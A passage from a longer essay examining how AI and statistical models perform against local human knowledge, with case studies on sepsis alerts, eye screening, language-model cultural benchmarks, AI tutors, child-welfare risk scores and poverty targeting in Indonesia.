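Sepsis kills many patients. Doctors can treat it if they catch it early, but early detection is difficult. In 2016 a team at Duke University's health system in North Carolina began building Sepsis Watch, which uses deep learning to estimate each patient's risk. The hospital's existing, simpler system sent so many pop-up alerts that staff had learned to ignore them. According to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, the team decided to send more selective alerts to the hospital's rapid response nurses, who would pass them on to doctors.

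The developers had not planned for what this would require of the nurses. Doctors were sometimes indifferent or suspicious, and asked why the system had flagged a particular patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the nurse practitioner Dina Sarro said in an article that Machine Learning Times carried. Nurses also did not usually call doctors with a risk score and expect the doctors to act on it.

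The nurses then worked out how to communicate scores to doctors without seeming to challenge them. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how they also used what they knew about the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins, who studied the project for *Repairing Innovation*, call this "repair work" and argue that people often overlook and undervalue it, although the tool depended on it.

Local knowledge made Sepsis Watch usable, but nurses contributed most of that knowledge after the developers had built the model. The developers had involved clinicians and considered who should receive the alerts, but they overlooked how a nurse persuades a busy doctor. They were building the tool for their own hospital, so universalism is unlikely to explain the oversight.

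Elish worked with the Duke team during her research and co-wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), a paper about the tool. This probably gave her better access, but it may also have made her kinder to the project. A 2018 paper by Elish drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation, enough to notice how nurses handled a sceptical doctor but not to tell whether patients did better. Elish and Watkins generalise well beyond one hospital when they write, in a passage that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes, that technological innovation "will always require corresponding repair work".

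### A chatbot built on a general-purpose model

Developers now often start with a large language model that can already answer questions on almost any subject. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 12-week study of one such team in 2025. Its three developers were building a chatbot to advise lecturers at a private US university on their teaching. Experienced educators at the university's teaching centre already did this in person, and the developers wanted to use their expertise in the chatbot.

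The developers first hoped to record real consultations. But lecturers sometimes came to the centre when they were vulnerable, and recording could have put them off or damaged their trust. They staged four conversations instead, but these took too much work to clean up. They then built a simulator in which a language model played a lecturer with a problem and an expert typed a reply. Eighteen paid experts produced more than 130 conversations.

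The developers judged that this was still too little data for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on examples of a particular task), so they generated 1,000 artificial conversations modelled on the experts' conversations. They ran out of time to check these directly and looked only at how the chatbot performed after training on them.

Something similar happened when the developers evaluated the chatbot. They drafted criteria for good advice from material they found online, but found these too generic. They then held three workshops, each with two experts, to improve the criteria. The experts made the criteria more descriptive, but their edits were mostly small because they couldn't immediately see how a change affected the scores. They then found rating the chatbot's answers too tedious, so the developers took over, together with another language model that scored answers automatically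 but sometimes inconsistently.

The experts' knowledge therefore shaped the chatbot, but less directly at each stage. One expert joked uneasily about giving "all my tips and tricks" to a simulator that they said was trying to take their job. Szymanski and colleagues did not study the chatbot in use, so nobody knows whether it would have given better advice if the experts had stayed more involved.

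These developers did not believe that algorithms suit every problem. One rejected standard measures such as fluency because they "can be used for every LLM task", and said it was important to trust human involvement more. But they were short of time, and a general-purpose model let them imitate the experts quickly. Some of the knowledge was also missing for a good reason, because the centre was protecting the people who had confided in it.

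### Universalism, budgets and deadlines

Interviews and observation are good ways to learn how exclusion happens and what it is like for the people involved, but they are less useful for learning why it happens. The developers whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed often blamed deadlines and small budgets. Clients expected "magic" from AI and didn't want to pay for good data, while employers and conferences rewarded new models. Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli, who studied a data-labelling team at an Indian start-up, likewise found that the preferences of investors and clients shaped how the company organised the work.

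The same thing happens in research that doesn't involve AI. McLellan and Eyre's *Rethinking rigor, knowledge hierarchies, and deskilled data collectors* describes agricultural studies in which distant scientists design household surveys and hire field officers to carry them out, using protocols meant to require as little skill as possible. This closely resembles what Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan found, so the cause may be the wish to collect uniform data from a distance, which predates machine learning.

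But people notice a deadline more easily than an assumption that all their colleagues share, as Harding pointed out about scientists. Interviews may therefore make universalism look less important than it is. Because Forsythe also watched the builders of expert systems work, she could identify assumptions they did not state, but an ethnographer can only watch a few labs.

Some signs suggest that beliefs matter too. Sambasivan and colleagues mention a joke, usually attributed to the speech-recognition researcher Frederick Jelinek, that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. They think it reflects hostility to subject experts. Their interviewees had also learned AI from clean, ready-made datasets, which would have given them little reason to wonder who collected the data or what it left out.

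The differences between countries in the same study suggest that circumstances matter as well. Cascades from a lack of subject knowledge affected four of 16 practitioners in the American group, 11 of 23 in the Indian group and eight of 14 in the African group. The American group mostly used existing data, while the others usually had to collect their own through local partners, often with little money. The groups are too small and too different for a firm conclusion. A better test would compare teams with the same budget and deadline but different beliefs about where their methods apply, and none of these studies does that.

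## How well do AI models hold up when moved to a new place?

The poaching model in India failed in the place its developers intended it for. Many organisations buy models trained on somebody else's cases, which adds the risk of distribution shift, a difference between the cases in the training data and the cases people later use the model on. This shift can cause problems even when the model performs as well as before.

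### The same model where a disease is rarer

Suppose hospitals A and B use the same model to look for a disease. The model raises an alarm for 90 percent of patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 90 percent of patients who don't (its specificity). Each hospital has 1,000 patients, but the disease is one-tenth as common at B as at A.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
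| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 990 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 50% | 92% |

A nurse at hospital A who answers an alarm finds a sick patient half the time. At hospital B it happens once in 12 alarms, and the nurses may well start to ignore them. If p is the share of patients who have the disease, the share of alarms that are correct is

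sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

A vendor could truthfully advertise "90 percent" to both hospitals, but a buyer who didn't know p couldn't tell how much to trust the alarms.

Part of this is easy to fix by recalibration, which means adjusting a model's stated probabilities to fit local conditions. At hospital A, an alarm means even odds that the patient is sick. Before any alarm, the odds of being sick are 1 to 9 at A and 1 to 99 at B, which is 11 times lower. Dividing the even odds by 11 gives 1 to 11, or one chance in 12, which matches the table. Hospital B only needs to know how common the disease is among its own patients to make this correction. But recalibration doesn't remove any false alarms. To do that, the hospital could raise the threshold, the score at which the alarm sounds, but it would miss more sick patients.

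The calculation also assumes that sick patients' data follow the same pattern in both hospitals, and that healthy patients' data do too. If the disease takes a different form at B, or if B's doctors order different tests, sensitivity and specificity will change as well, and B will need outcomes from its own patients. A court that adopts another court's risk score likewise usually needs outcomes from its own defendants.

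### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that predicts sepsis. Unlike Sepsis Watch, which Duke had built for its own hospital, Epic's model went to hundreds of hospitals.

Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alarm in 18 percent of the stays and still missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. It caught only 183 patients whom doctors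 had not given antibiotics in time, the group a warning could have helped most.

Some of the fall from 0.76 or more to 0.63 probably reflects a stricter test rather than the move to Michigan. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and billing practices differ between hospitals. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and discarded scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

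*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that this first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 at other hospitals, but the studies behind those results used different methods. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They applied one definition of sepsis to 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The first version's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so place matters even within one country.

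Wong and colleagues mainly studied the second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model than the first version, and a hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still had the old version. The new version did better than the old one at all four sites. To compare the sites, they used the score cutoff at each that caught 60 percent of its sepsis cases.

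| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that caught 60% of cases | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The model had its best AUC at MetroHealth, where it falsely flagged only 4 percent of patients without sepsis, compared with 12 percent in Oregon. But a smaller share of its alarms were correct at MetroHealth, because sepsis was less than a third as common there. The scores also meant different things in different places. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases.

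All four health systems had fine-tuned the new version before using it, so the study can't separate the benefits of fine-tuning from those of Epic's redesign. Even after fine-tuning, performance differed between sites. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting sepsis that begins before patients arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital, and that Michigan and Oregon, as referral centres, have more complicated patients. If so, some of the difference may arise because Michigan's patients are harder for any model to predict, including one built there, rather than because the model failed to adapt.

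The new version's figures may also slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers' definition of sepsis depended partly on doctors ordering antibiotics and cultures, which an alarm could prompt them to do. Although the AUCs look good, a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

### Eye screening in Thailand and India

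A model can give accurate answers in a new place and still be poorly suited to conditions there. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so Thai nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to specialists. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that there were about 4.5 million patients to 200 specialists and that an answer could take ten weeks. Google's deep-learning system could in principle give one in ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90 percent.

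For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's eye-screening system at 11 Thai clinics. The developers had trained the system on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images were told to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't easily miss work. Some nurses were frustrated because they thought the rejected images showed healthy eyes. The system also had to send each image over the internet, and one nurse complained that on a slow connection the clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

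The shift in image quality therefore showed up mostly as delays and extra journeys, which accuracy measures don't capture. Researchers had to visit the clinics to notice them. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team then changed the procedure so that an eye specialist reviewed a rejected image alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. The system also had clear benefits. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool.

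*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured the system's accuracy at nine Thai sites. Among 7,651 patients, it was 94.7 percent accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight, about the same as the regional specialists who checked its results. The study left out anyone whose eyes the nurses couldn't photograph, so it doesn't fully answer the complaints from the clinics, but it does show that the model could still recognise the disease in a new place. Google has since announced a partnership to support about a million screenings in Thailand over ten years.

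The same company's system also did well in India, where clinics have used it on more than 600,000 patients. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 patients and found a sensitivity of 97.0 percent and a specificity of 96.4 percent for severe disease. Several of the researchers worked for Google, but a random sample from routine use is a stronger test than most models get.

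Another model did much worse there. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a commercial product whose developers in Singapore had used photographs taken by experts on fixed hospital cameras, after drops had widened the patients' pupils. In India, field workers with little training went from house to house with handheld cameras and used no drops. The model identified only 63 percent of the eyes that needed a referral, and about 70 percent of the eyes it flagged did not need one.

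*Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* reports that a model trained instead on handheld pictures from 20 Indian sites had a sensitivity of 94 percent and a specificity of 96 percent. The comparison favors this second model, because its developers tested it on pictures from the same project that supplied its training data. Still, both teams used deep learning, so the method seems to have been portable even though the first model was not. The second team needed local photographs, which the field workers took.

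Accuracy varies by product as well as by place. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several AI products in India and found sensitivities from 60 to 98 percent and specificities from 14 to 96 percent. An Indian health official who read only about Google's results could easily buy a much less accurate product.

### Treatment predictions that failed in new trials

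In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which schizophrenia patients a drug would help. They used data on 1,513 patients from five international drug trials, which all measured symptoms on the same scale after four weeks. Their models used 217 pieces of information about each patient, including age, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict whether symptoms would go into remission.

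They scored each model by its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is chance. When they tested models on the same patients they had trained them on, the average was 0.72. When they held back a tenth of a trial's patients at a time and tested on those, the average fell to 0.60. When they tested models from one trial on patients from another, it fell to 0.54, and only three of the 20 pairings beat chance.

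The drop from 0.72 to 0.60, two-thirds of the total, happened within the original trial. It came from overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that don't recur even in similar patients. The move to a new trial accounts for the remaining 0.06, which is small but was most of the 0.10 by which the models still beat chance.

A common remedy for poor transfer is to train on data from more places. Chekroud and colleagues tried this by training on four trials and testing on the fifth, and the average was again 0.54. Four trials may be too few, especially as one involved teenagers, another older adults and a third people in their first episode of illness. But there was little sign of transfer even between the most similar trials.

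Chekroud and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the patients differed too much between trials, the trials hadn't collected the right information, or the outcomes depended too heavily on context. The second explanation would help explain why eye-screening models hold up better in new places. A photograph of a damaged retina contains most of what a specialist needs for a diagnosis, but the trial data left out information such as patients' social circumstances, which other researchers have found to predict how well treatment works.

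### The "myth of generalisability"

One response to such failures is to demand that models work in more places, but Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, think people in medicine already demand this too often. Many journals require authors to test a model on patients from elsewhere, partly because widely relevant articles attract more readers. Vendors like general models because they can spread the cost of development over many hospitals. Futoma and colleagues argue that the result is often a model that is mediocre everywhere rather than excellent in some places.

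Futoma and colleagues imagine that hospital A builds a model to find patients at risk of a contagious infection, and that it helps to prevent outbreaks. A rural hospital, B, adopts the model and gets poor results. Without anyone noticing, the model had depended on A's programme to control the use of antibiotics, which B doesn't have. Futoma and colleagues ask whether A should now stop using the model and answer "Of course not", because A's patients benefit whether or not B's do.

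They also argue that local models can have an advantage over models that have to work everywhere. Doctors adapt to the patients and equipment they have, so information about local practice is often highly predictive, and a model built for every hospital can't make full use of it. For instance, many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment. A model that predicts these deaths is partly predicting what a hospital's doctors and families will decide, which varies between hospitals.

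*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a study of predictions in intensive care, found that simple models trained only on a hospital's own data often did better than complex ones from outside. This gives some support to the case for local models. But simpler models also transferred better between hospitals, so a hospital may not always have to choose between a model that suits it and one that works elsewhere.

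There are good reasons to keep testing models elsewhere. Hospital A could not have known what its model depended on until Hospital B tried it, and if A later dropped its antibiotic policy, its own patients would be in the same position as B's. Futoma and colleagues accept the second point and insist that a model must keep working over time in the hospital that uses it. Small hospitals are a harder problem for their view because they may have too little data of their own. Futoma and colleagues suggest that such a hospital could borrow another's method for preparing data and monitoring a model, but this would not give it more patient data.

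Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, start from the opposite assumption, that poor generalisation is a central obstacle for medical AI and that researchers should try to overcome it. They examine selective prediction, in which a model gives no answer for cases it is likely to get wrong. The Thai system did something like this when it rejected blurred images. Rejecting them avoided some mistakes, but someone still had to examine those patients, which at first meant sending them to another clinic.

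The two positions are closer than the word "myth" suggests. Futoma and colleagues accept that broad generality may be feasible for some uses of medical images, such as those for diabetic eye disease. They also want it in research on the biology of a disease, where a result shouldn't depend on which brand of machine took the measurements. They object to requiring it of every model, and the sepsis results support this objection because a hospital learns more from testing a model on its own patients than from an average over patients elsewhere.

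### What language models know about particular places

Large language models are trained on broader data than any hospital model, so they are a good test of how much that breadth helps in new places. *Global PIQA* (2025) contains common-sense questions in 141 language varieties, written by hand by more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries. The best models did well overall, but on a set of questions that the researchers had translated into many languages, accuracy differed by as much as 68 percent between languages. These questions were meant to be fairly neutral between cultures, so the difference probably reflects how well models handle each language more than what they know about local customs.

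*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) separates "region-anchored" facts, which concern a particular region but are widely documented, from "region-embedded" knowledge, which appears mainly in local sources. Four of the leading models scored 14.5 points lower on the embedded kind. Models with freely downloadable weights were less accurate overall, the best of them by 12.4 points, but their gap between the two kinds was almost the same, at 14.4 points. Better models therefore seem to do better on both kinds without narrowing the gap. But the embedded questions may simply be harder, even for people from the region.

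Sometimes a model has cultural knowledge but fails to show it because of the language of the question. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) reports tests of about 80 models on cultural knowledge, in English and in local languages. Almost all the models were better at English in general, which made English look like the best language to ask in. After separating out this general skill, the researchers found that nearly all the models could access more cultural knowledge in the local language. For these models, improving their Greek or Persian might help as much as adding more facts about Greece or Iran.

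Most of these tests treat a country or a language as one place. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,132 questions to test whether models can tell the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica apart. Regional knowledge is closer to what Hayek and Scott meant by local knowledge, though a French region still has far more people than the group of pilots who know a harbour.

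### Who writes the tests

The tests used to compare language models also reflect the people who write them. Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, audited two that developers and buyers use. One is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. It includes 128 questions about Colombia, but 117 of them ask when a municipality was founded, and Zahra and colleagues traced these to a single contributor. Without the Colombian questions, only 5.4 percent of the test concerns the Global South.

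Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In a sample of 600 conversations from the platform, 76 percent were in English, the language of an estimated 26 percent of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. A model could therefore get much worse at Indonesian without its ranking changing noticeably.

These counts are the strongest part of the audit. The scores Zahra and colleagues gave every SimpleQA question for six kinds of cultural narrowness are much less reliable. Two people scored a sample of the questions separately and then discussed their differences, but their agreement remained low on three of the six kinds. On two of those, including whether a question neglects the Global South, it was worse than chance. The audit's headline claim is that every question requires checking in English-language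 archives, but every question got the middle score for this, which the scoring guide defines as mainly English with alternatives available.

Zahra and colleagues also object that questions with one indisputable answer favour written knowledge. SimpleQA can test whether a model knows a town's founding date, but not whether it knows what residents remember about the town before it had a charter. This is a fair point about what SimpleQA can measure, and OpenAI was open about the test's narrow scope. It would be a mistake to treat a high score as evidence that a model knows the world in general. The officials in Ohio, for example, could not have used the score to judge how well a model handles Nepali written in Latin letters.

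### Three trials of AI tutors

Tests of a model's knowledge don't show whether people in a place benefit from using it. Three randomised trials of AI tutors measured the benefit more directly and got very different results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that eight weeks of lessons with the company's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out students' scores are), more than a typical year's progress. Stronger students gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that in 18 Tennessee middle schools, the Khan Academy learning site with an AI tutor produced small gains, similar to those it produces without one. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that access to a tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard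 deviations compared with other sections of the same course.

The better results in Sierra Leone don't show that AI tutors work better there than in the United States, where companies build them, because almost everything else about the trials differed too. The three trials used different tools with students of different ages. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, while students in Tennessee seldom opened the tutor at all. One trial measured maths scores and another measured course grades, which can fall if students rely on a tutor for homework and then sit an exam without it. The unit of measurement also varies in meaning from class to class, because a standard deviation represents less learning when students are at similar levels than when their levels vary widely.

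The three trials differ in at least four ways, so nobody can say how much of the result is due to the place. To find out, researchers would have to give the same tutor to students of the same age, for the same lessons, in several countries. They would also have to decide whether teachers should lead the sessions everywhere. Teachers in Sierra Leone presumably knew which of their pupils were stuck and when to put the tutor away, and some of the gain may have come from the teachers' help.

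## When local judgment and a general algorithm disagree, which is right more often?

A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital and still predict better than the doctors there. To find out whether replacing local judgment with a model makes decisions worse, researchers have to count the errors of both. They began making such comparisons in the 1920s, and the results mostly favour the model.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

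In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. The clinical method is to think the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, and reach a judgment. The statistical method is to put the facts into an equation or table that always gives the same answer for the same facts. In hindsight, clinical judgment was not clearly more accurate in any of the studies.

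*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1943 study that compared counsellors with an equation at predicting the grades of first-year college students. The equation used only an aptitude score and high school grades. The counsellors had both of these, several other test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

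By 1996 there were 136 such studies, on outcomes ranging from medical diagnoses to parole violations and bankruptcies. Grove and Meehl counted a difference as decisive if it was at least as large as the gap between 50 and 60 percent correct. By this standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in eight, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64. The clinicians always had at least as much information as the formula used, and usually had more. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average.

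Experienced clinicians did about as well against the formula as inexperienced ones. This is surprising if people learn a place or a job by working in it, as Scott's harbour pilots do. One possible reason is that clinicians get less feedback on their judgments. A pilot who misjudges a sandbar finds out within minutes, but a prison psychiatrist may never hear what became of a prisoner after release.

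Some clinicians objected that a formula developed elsewhere might not suit their own patients. Grove and Meehl reply that a formula with a 20 percent advantage over clinicians could lose half of it in a new setting and still be more accurate. They add that a clinic's staff also bring habits of judgment from the other places where they trained. This is a good answer when the formula starts with a large advantage, but it had no such advantage in about half of the studies. In those cases, a drop in accuracy like that of Epic's sepsis model in Michigan could easily make the formula less accurate than the clinicians. Grove and Meehl suggest having someone tally hits and misses for a few hundred local cases, which a clerk could do.

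The results count less against local knowledge than they seem to, because a formula can use what people notice. In 1941 a researcher built a scale to predict which schizophrenia patients would improve after electroshock treatment. Many of its 30 inputs were the psychiatrists' impressions. The scale correctly predicted 90 percent of the remissions, while the psychiatric staff predicted 52 percent. The staff evidently noticed useful things about their patients but combined them badly. A nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn is still local knowledge when an equation determines its weight.

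### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which anyone should ignore the formula. If an equation gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that the professor broke his leg this morning, the friend should bet against the equation. The injury is decisive, but too rare for a researcher to have thought of including it.

People think they see broken legs more often than they do. Suppose a formula gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 80 cases out of 100. Someone who overrides it in ten cases improves the total only if the formula was wrong in more than five of them. If they choose the ten at random, the formula will be wrong in about two, and the total will fall from 80 to about 74.

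A similar rule holds when the prediction is a number, such as a household's weekly spending. Call the formula's error in a particular case e, and split it into k, the part that a local person knows about, and r, the part that nobody knows. The person tries to correct the prediction by k but actually changes it by k + u, where u is noise from a bad mood, say, or a misleading rumour. The error that remains is

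e − (k + u) = r − u

Let K, R and N be the average squares of k, r and u. If the three quantities average zero and are unrelated to one another, the average squared error is K + R before the correction and R + N after it. The correction therefore helps only if K is greater than N, meaning that it adds more knowledge than noise.

For example, suppose a village leader knows things that would typically correct the formula by $4, so K is 16, but the leader's corrections are typically off by $5, so N is 25. The village would do better to leave the formula alone than to apply these corrections in full. It would do best to apply about 40 percent of each correction, because the best share is K / (K + N), or 16/41. This reduces the part of the error that the leader can affect from 16 to about 10. Even noisy knowledge therefore has some value, but people have to keep records to learn how noisy it is.

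### Hurricane forecasts and human-AI teams

The meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than the official US hurricane forecasts in the 2026 season up to September 6. It was as much as 30 percent better for forecasts five days ahead. The model and the official forecasts were about level on the strength of storms. Hurricane forecasters should be hard to beat, because they are highly trained and learn within days where each storm went.

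The forecasters at the National Hurricane Center could also see what AI models predicted. The center has used such models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). So on average, the forecasters would have predicted storm paths more accurately by copying one of their own tools. The sample is small, covering only part of one season, and forecasters may have good reasons to change a published path gradually. Even so, this looks like a case where N exceeded K.

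Predicting a storm's path is a weak test of local knowledge, though, because the path depends on winds over a vast area, which nobody observes from one town. Residents know things that matter for an evacuation, such as which road floods first or which neighbours have no car, but this knowledge doesn't help predict the path.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to help on tasks where people had been more accurate than the AI, and to hurt where the AI had been more accurate. People who know a task well are presumably better at judging when to trust the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and as models improve, AI will probably be more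 accurate than people on more tasks.

Many of these experiments gave people and the AI much the same information, so people had little chance to correct the AI using a decisive fact it lacked. In child-protection offices, by contrast, staff hear things that never reach the model.

### Child-protection workers and risk scores

In the United States, people who suspect child abuse or neglect can call a hotline, and officials decide which families to investigate. By 2021, 26 states had considered using predictive software for child welfare, according to a survey that *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced one of the best-known tools in 2016. It uses public records to give each family a risk score from 1 to 20. Workers need a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating the highest-scoring families.

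For a time, a technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, so some families' scores were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*) compared the workers' decisions with the scores they saw and the scores they should have seen. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, and about 30 percent of the others. They had good reason to investigate the families with understated scores more often, since more than half of those investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families.

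The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool flagged some families for investigation unless a supervisor approved skipping it. Workers investigated 66 percent of all flagged families and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. Below the top of the scale, there was no clear sign that they noticed overstated scores. Caution may explain some of this, since a worker who ignores a high score risks leaving a child in danger.

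De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers could correct the scores because they heard the calls and could open the records that the tool had misread. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and people who start the job with the tool may lack that skill. But the study used the tool's own corrected score as its main standard, so it shows that workers can catch faulty data, which is a kind of broken leg, and is weaker evidence on whether they predict better than a properly working tool.

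*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a better test, a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate. The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children. Chance determined whether a team could see a family's risk score, which estimated how likely the county was to place a child in foster care within two years. The score reflected the family's past records but not the new allegation, which the team read for itself.

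Afterwards, children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A difference that large could arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. A broader index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect also improved slightly, and the evidence for that improvement was a little stronger.

The benefit came almost entirely from complicated cases, and the teams did not achieve it by obeying the score. They chose different families to investigate, but no more families than before and no more of the high-scoring ones. Their notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what was new.

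In the trial, teams sometimes chose not to investigate children with a very high score of 20. These children later did nearly 0.6 standard deviations worse than average on the hospital index when the teams had not seen the score, but only 0.1 worse when they had. The numbers are small, but the teams seem to have had good reasons for most of these overrides, and seeing the score seems to have helped them choose.

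Grimon and Mills could not test the score on its own because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. So they estimated how it would have done without the workers, using assumptions that favoured it. Workers with the score did slightly better than this estimate, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The paper's abstract overstates the certainty of this result.

The county deliberately limited the information the tool used, so the workers always had something to add and K in the formula above stayed large. This may be a better way to use local knowledge than asking people to second-guess a score built from everything they know.

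### Finding the poor in Indonesian villages

Governments that want to give money to poor families often lack reliable income records. In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) compared three ways of finding these families in 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods of about 54 households each. They randomly assigned one method to each neighbourhood, and the share of households to be paid was the same on average under all three. Working with the researchers, the government paid each chosen household about $3, a little more than an average day's wage.

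The first method was a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's consumption from things that are easy to see. Officials went door to door recording 49 facts, such as the type of roof and whether the family had a motorbike. The government fitted a separate formula for each district because the best signs of poverty varied so much between them, so the general method produced fairly local models. The formulas explained about half of the variation in consumption.

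In the second method, villagers met to rank every household. A facilitator hung a string across the room, held up two cards with names on them and asked which household was better off. He pinned both cards to the string, then asked where each remaining card belonged. This took about an hour and 40 minutes. In the third method, a hybrid, villagers ranked the households first, and officials then applied the formula to those near the bottom.

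Beforehand, a separate survey team had measured consumption in a sample of households. Alatas and colleagues counted an error whenever a household below a poverty line of about $2 a day per person did not receive the payment, or one above the line did.

| | Formula | Village ranking | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly paid or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Middle-income households wrongly paid | 23% | 30% | 28% |
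| Very poor households left out | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Written complaints per neighbourhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Neighbourhood heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Cost per neighbourhood, including villagers' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

The formula made somewhat fewer errors than the ranking, mostly because it was better at telling poor households from others near the poverty line. All three methods missed nearly half of the very poor. When Alatas and colleagues simulated a larger programme, the choice of method made no significant difference to the poverty rate. Villagers much preferred the ranking. The hybrid made errors similar to the ranking's and cost the most.

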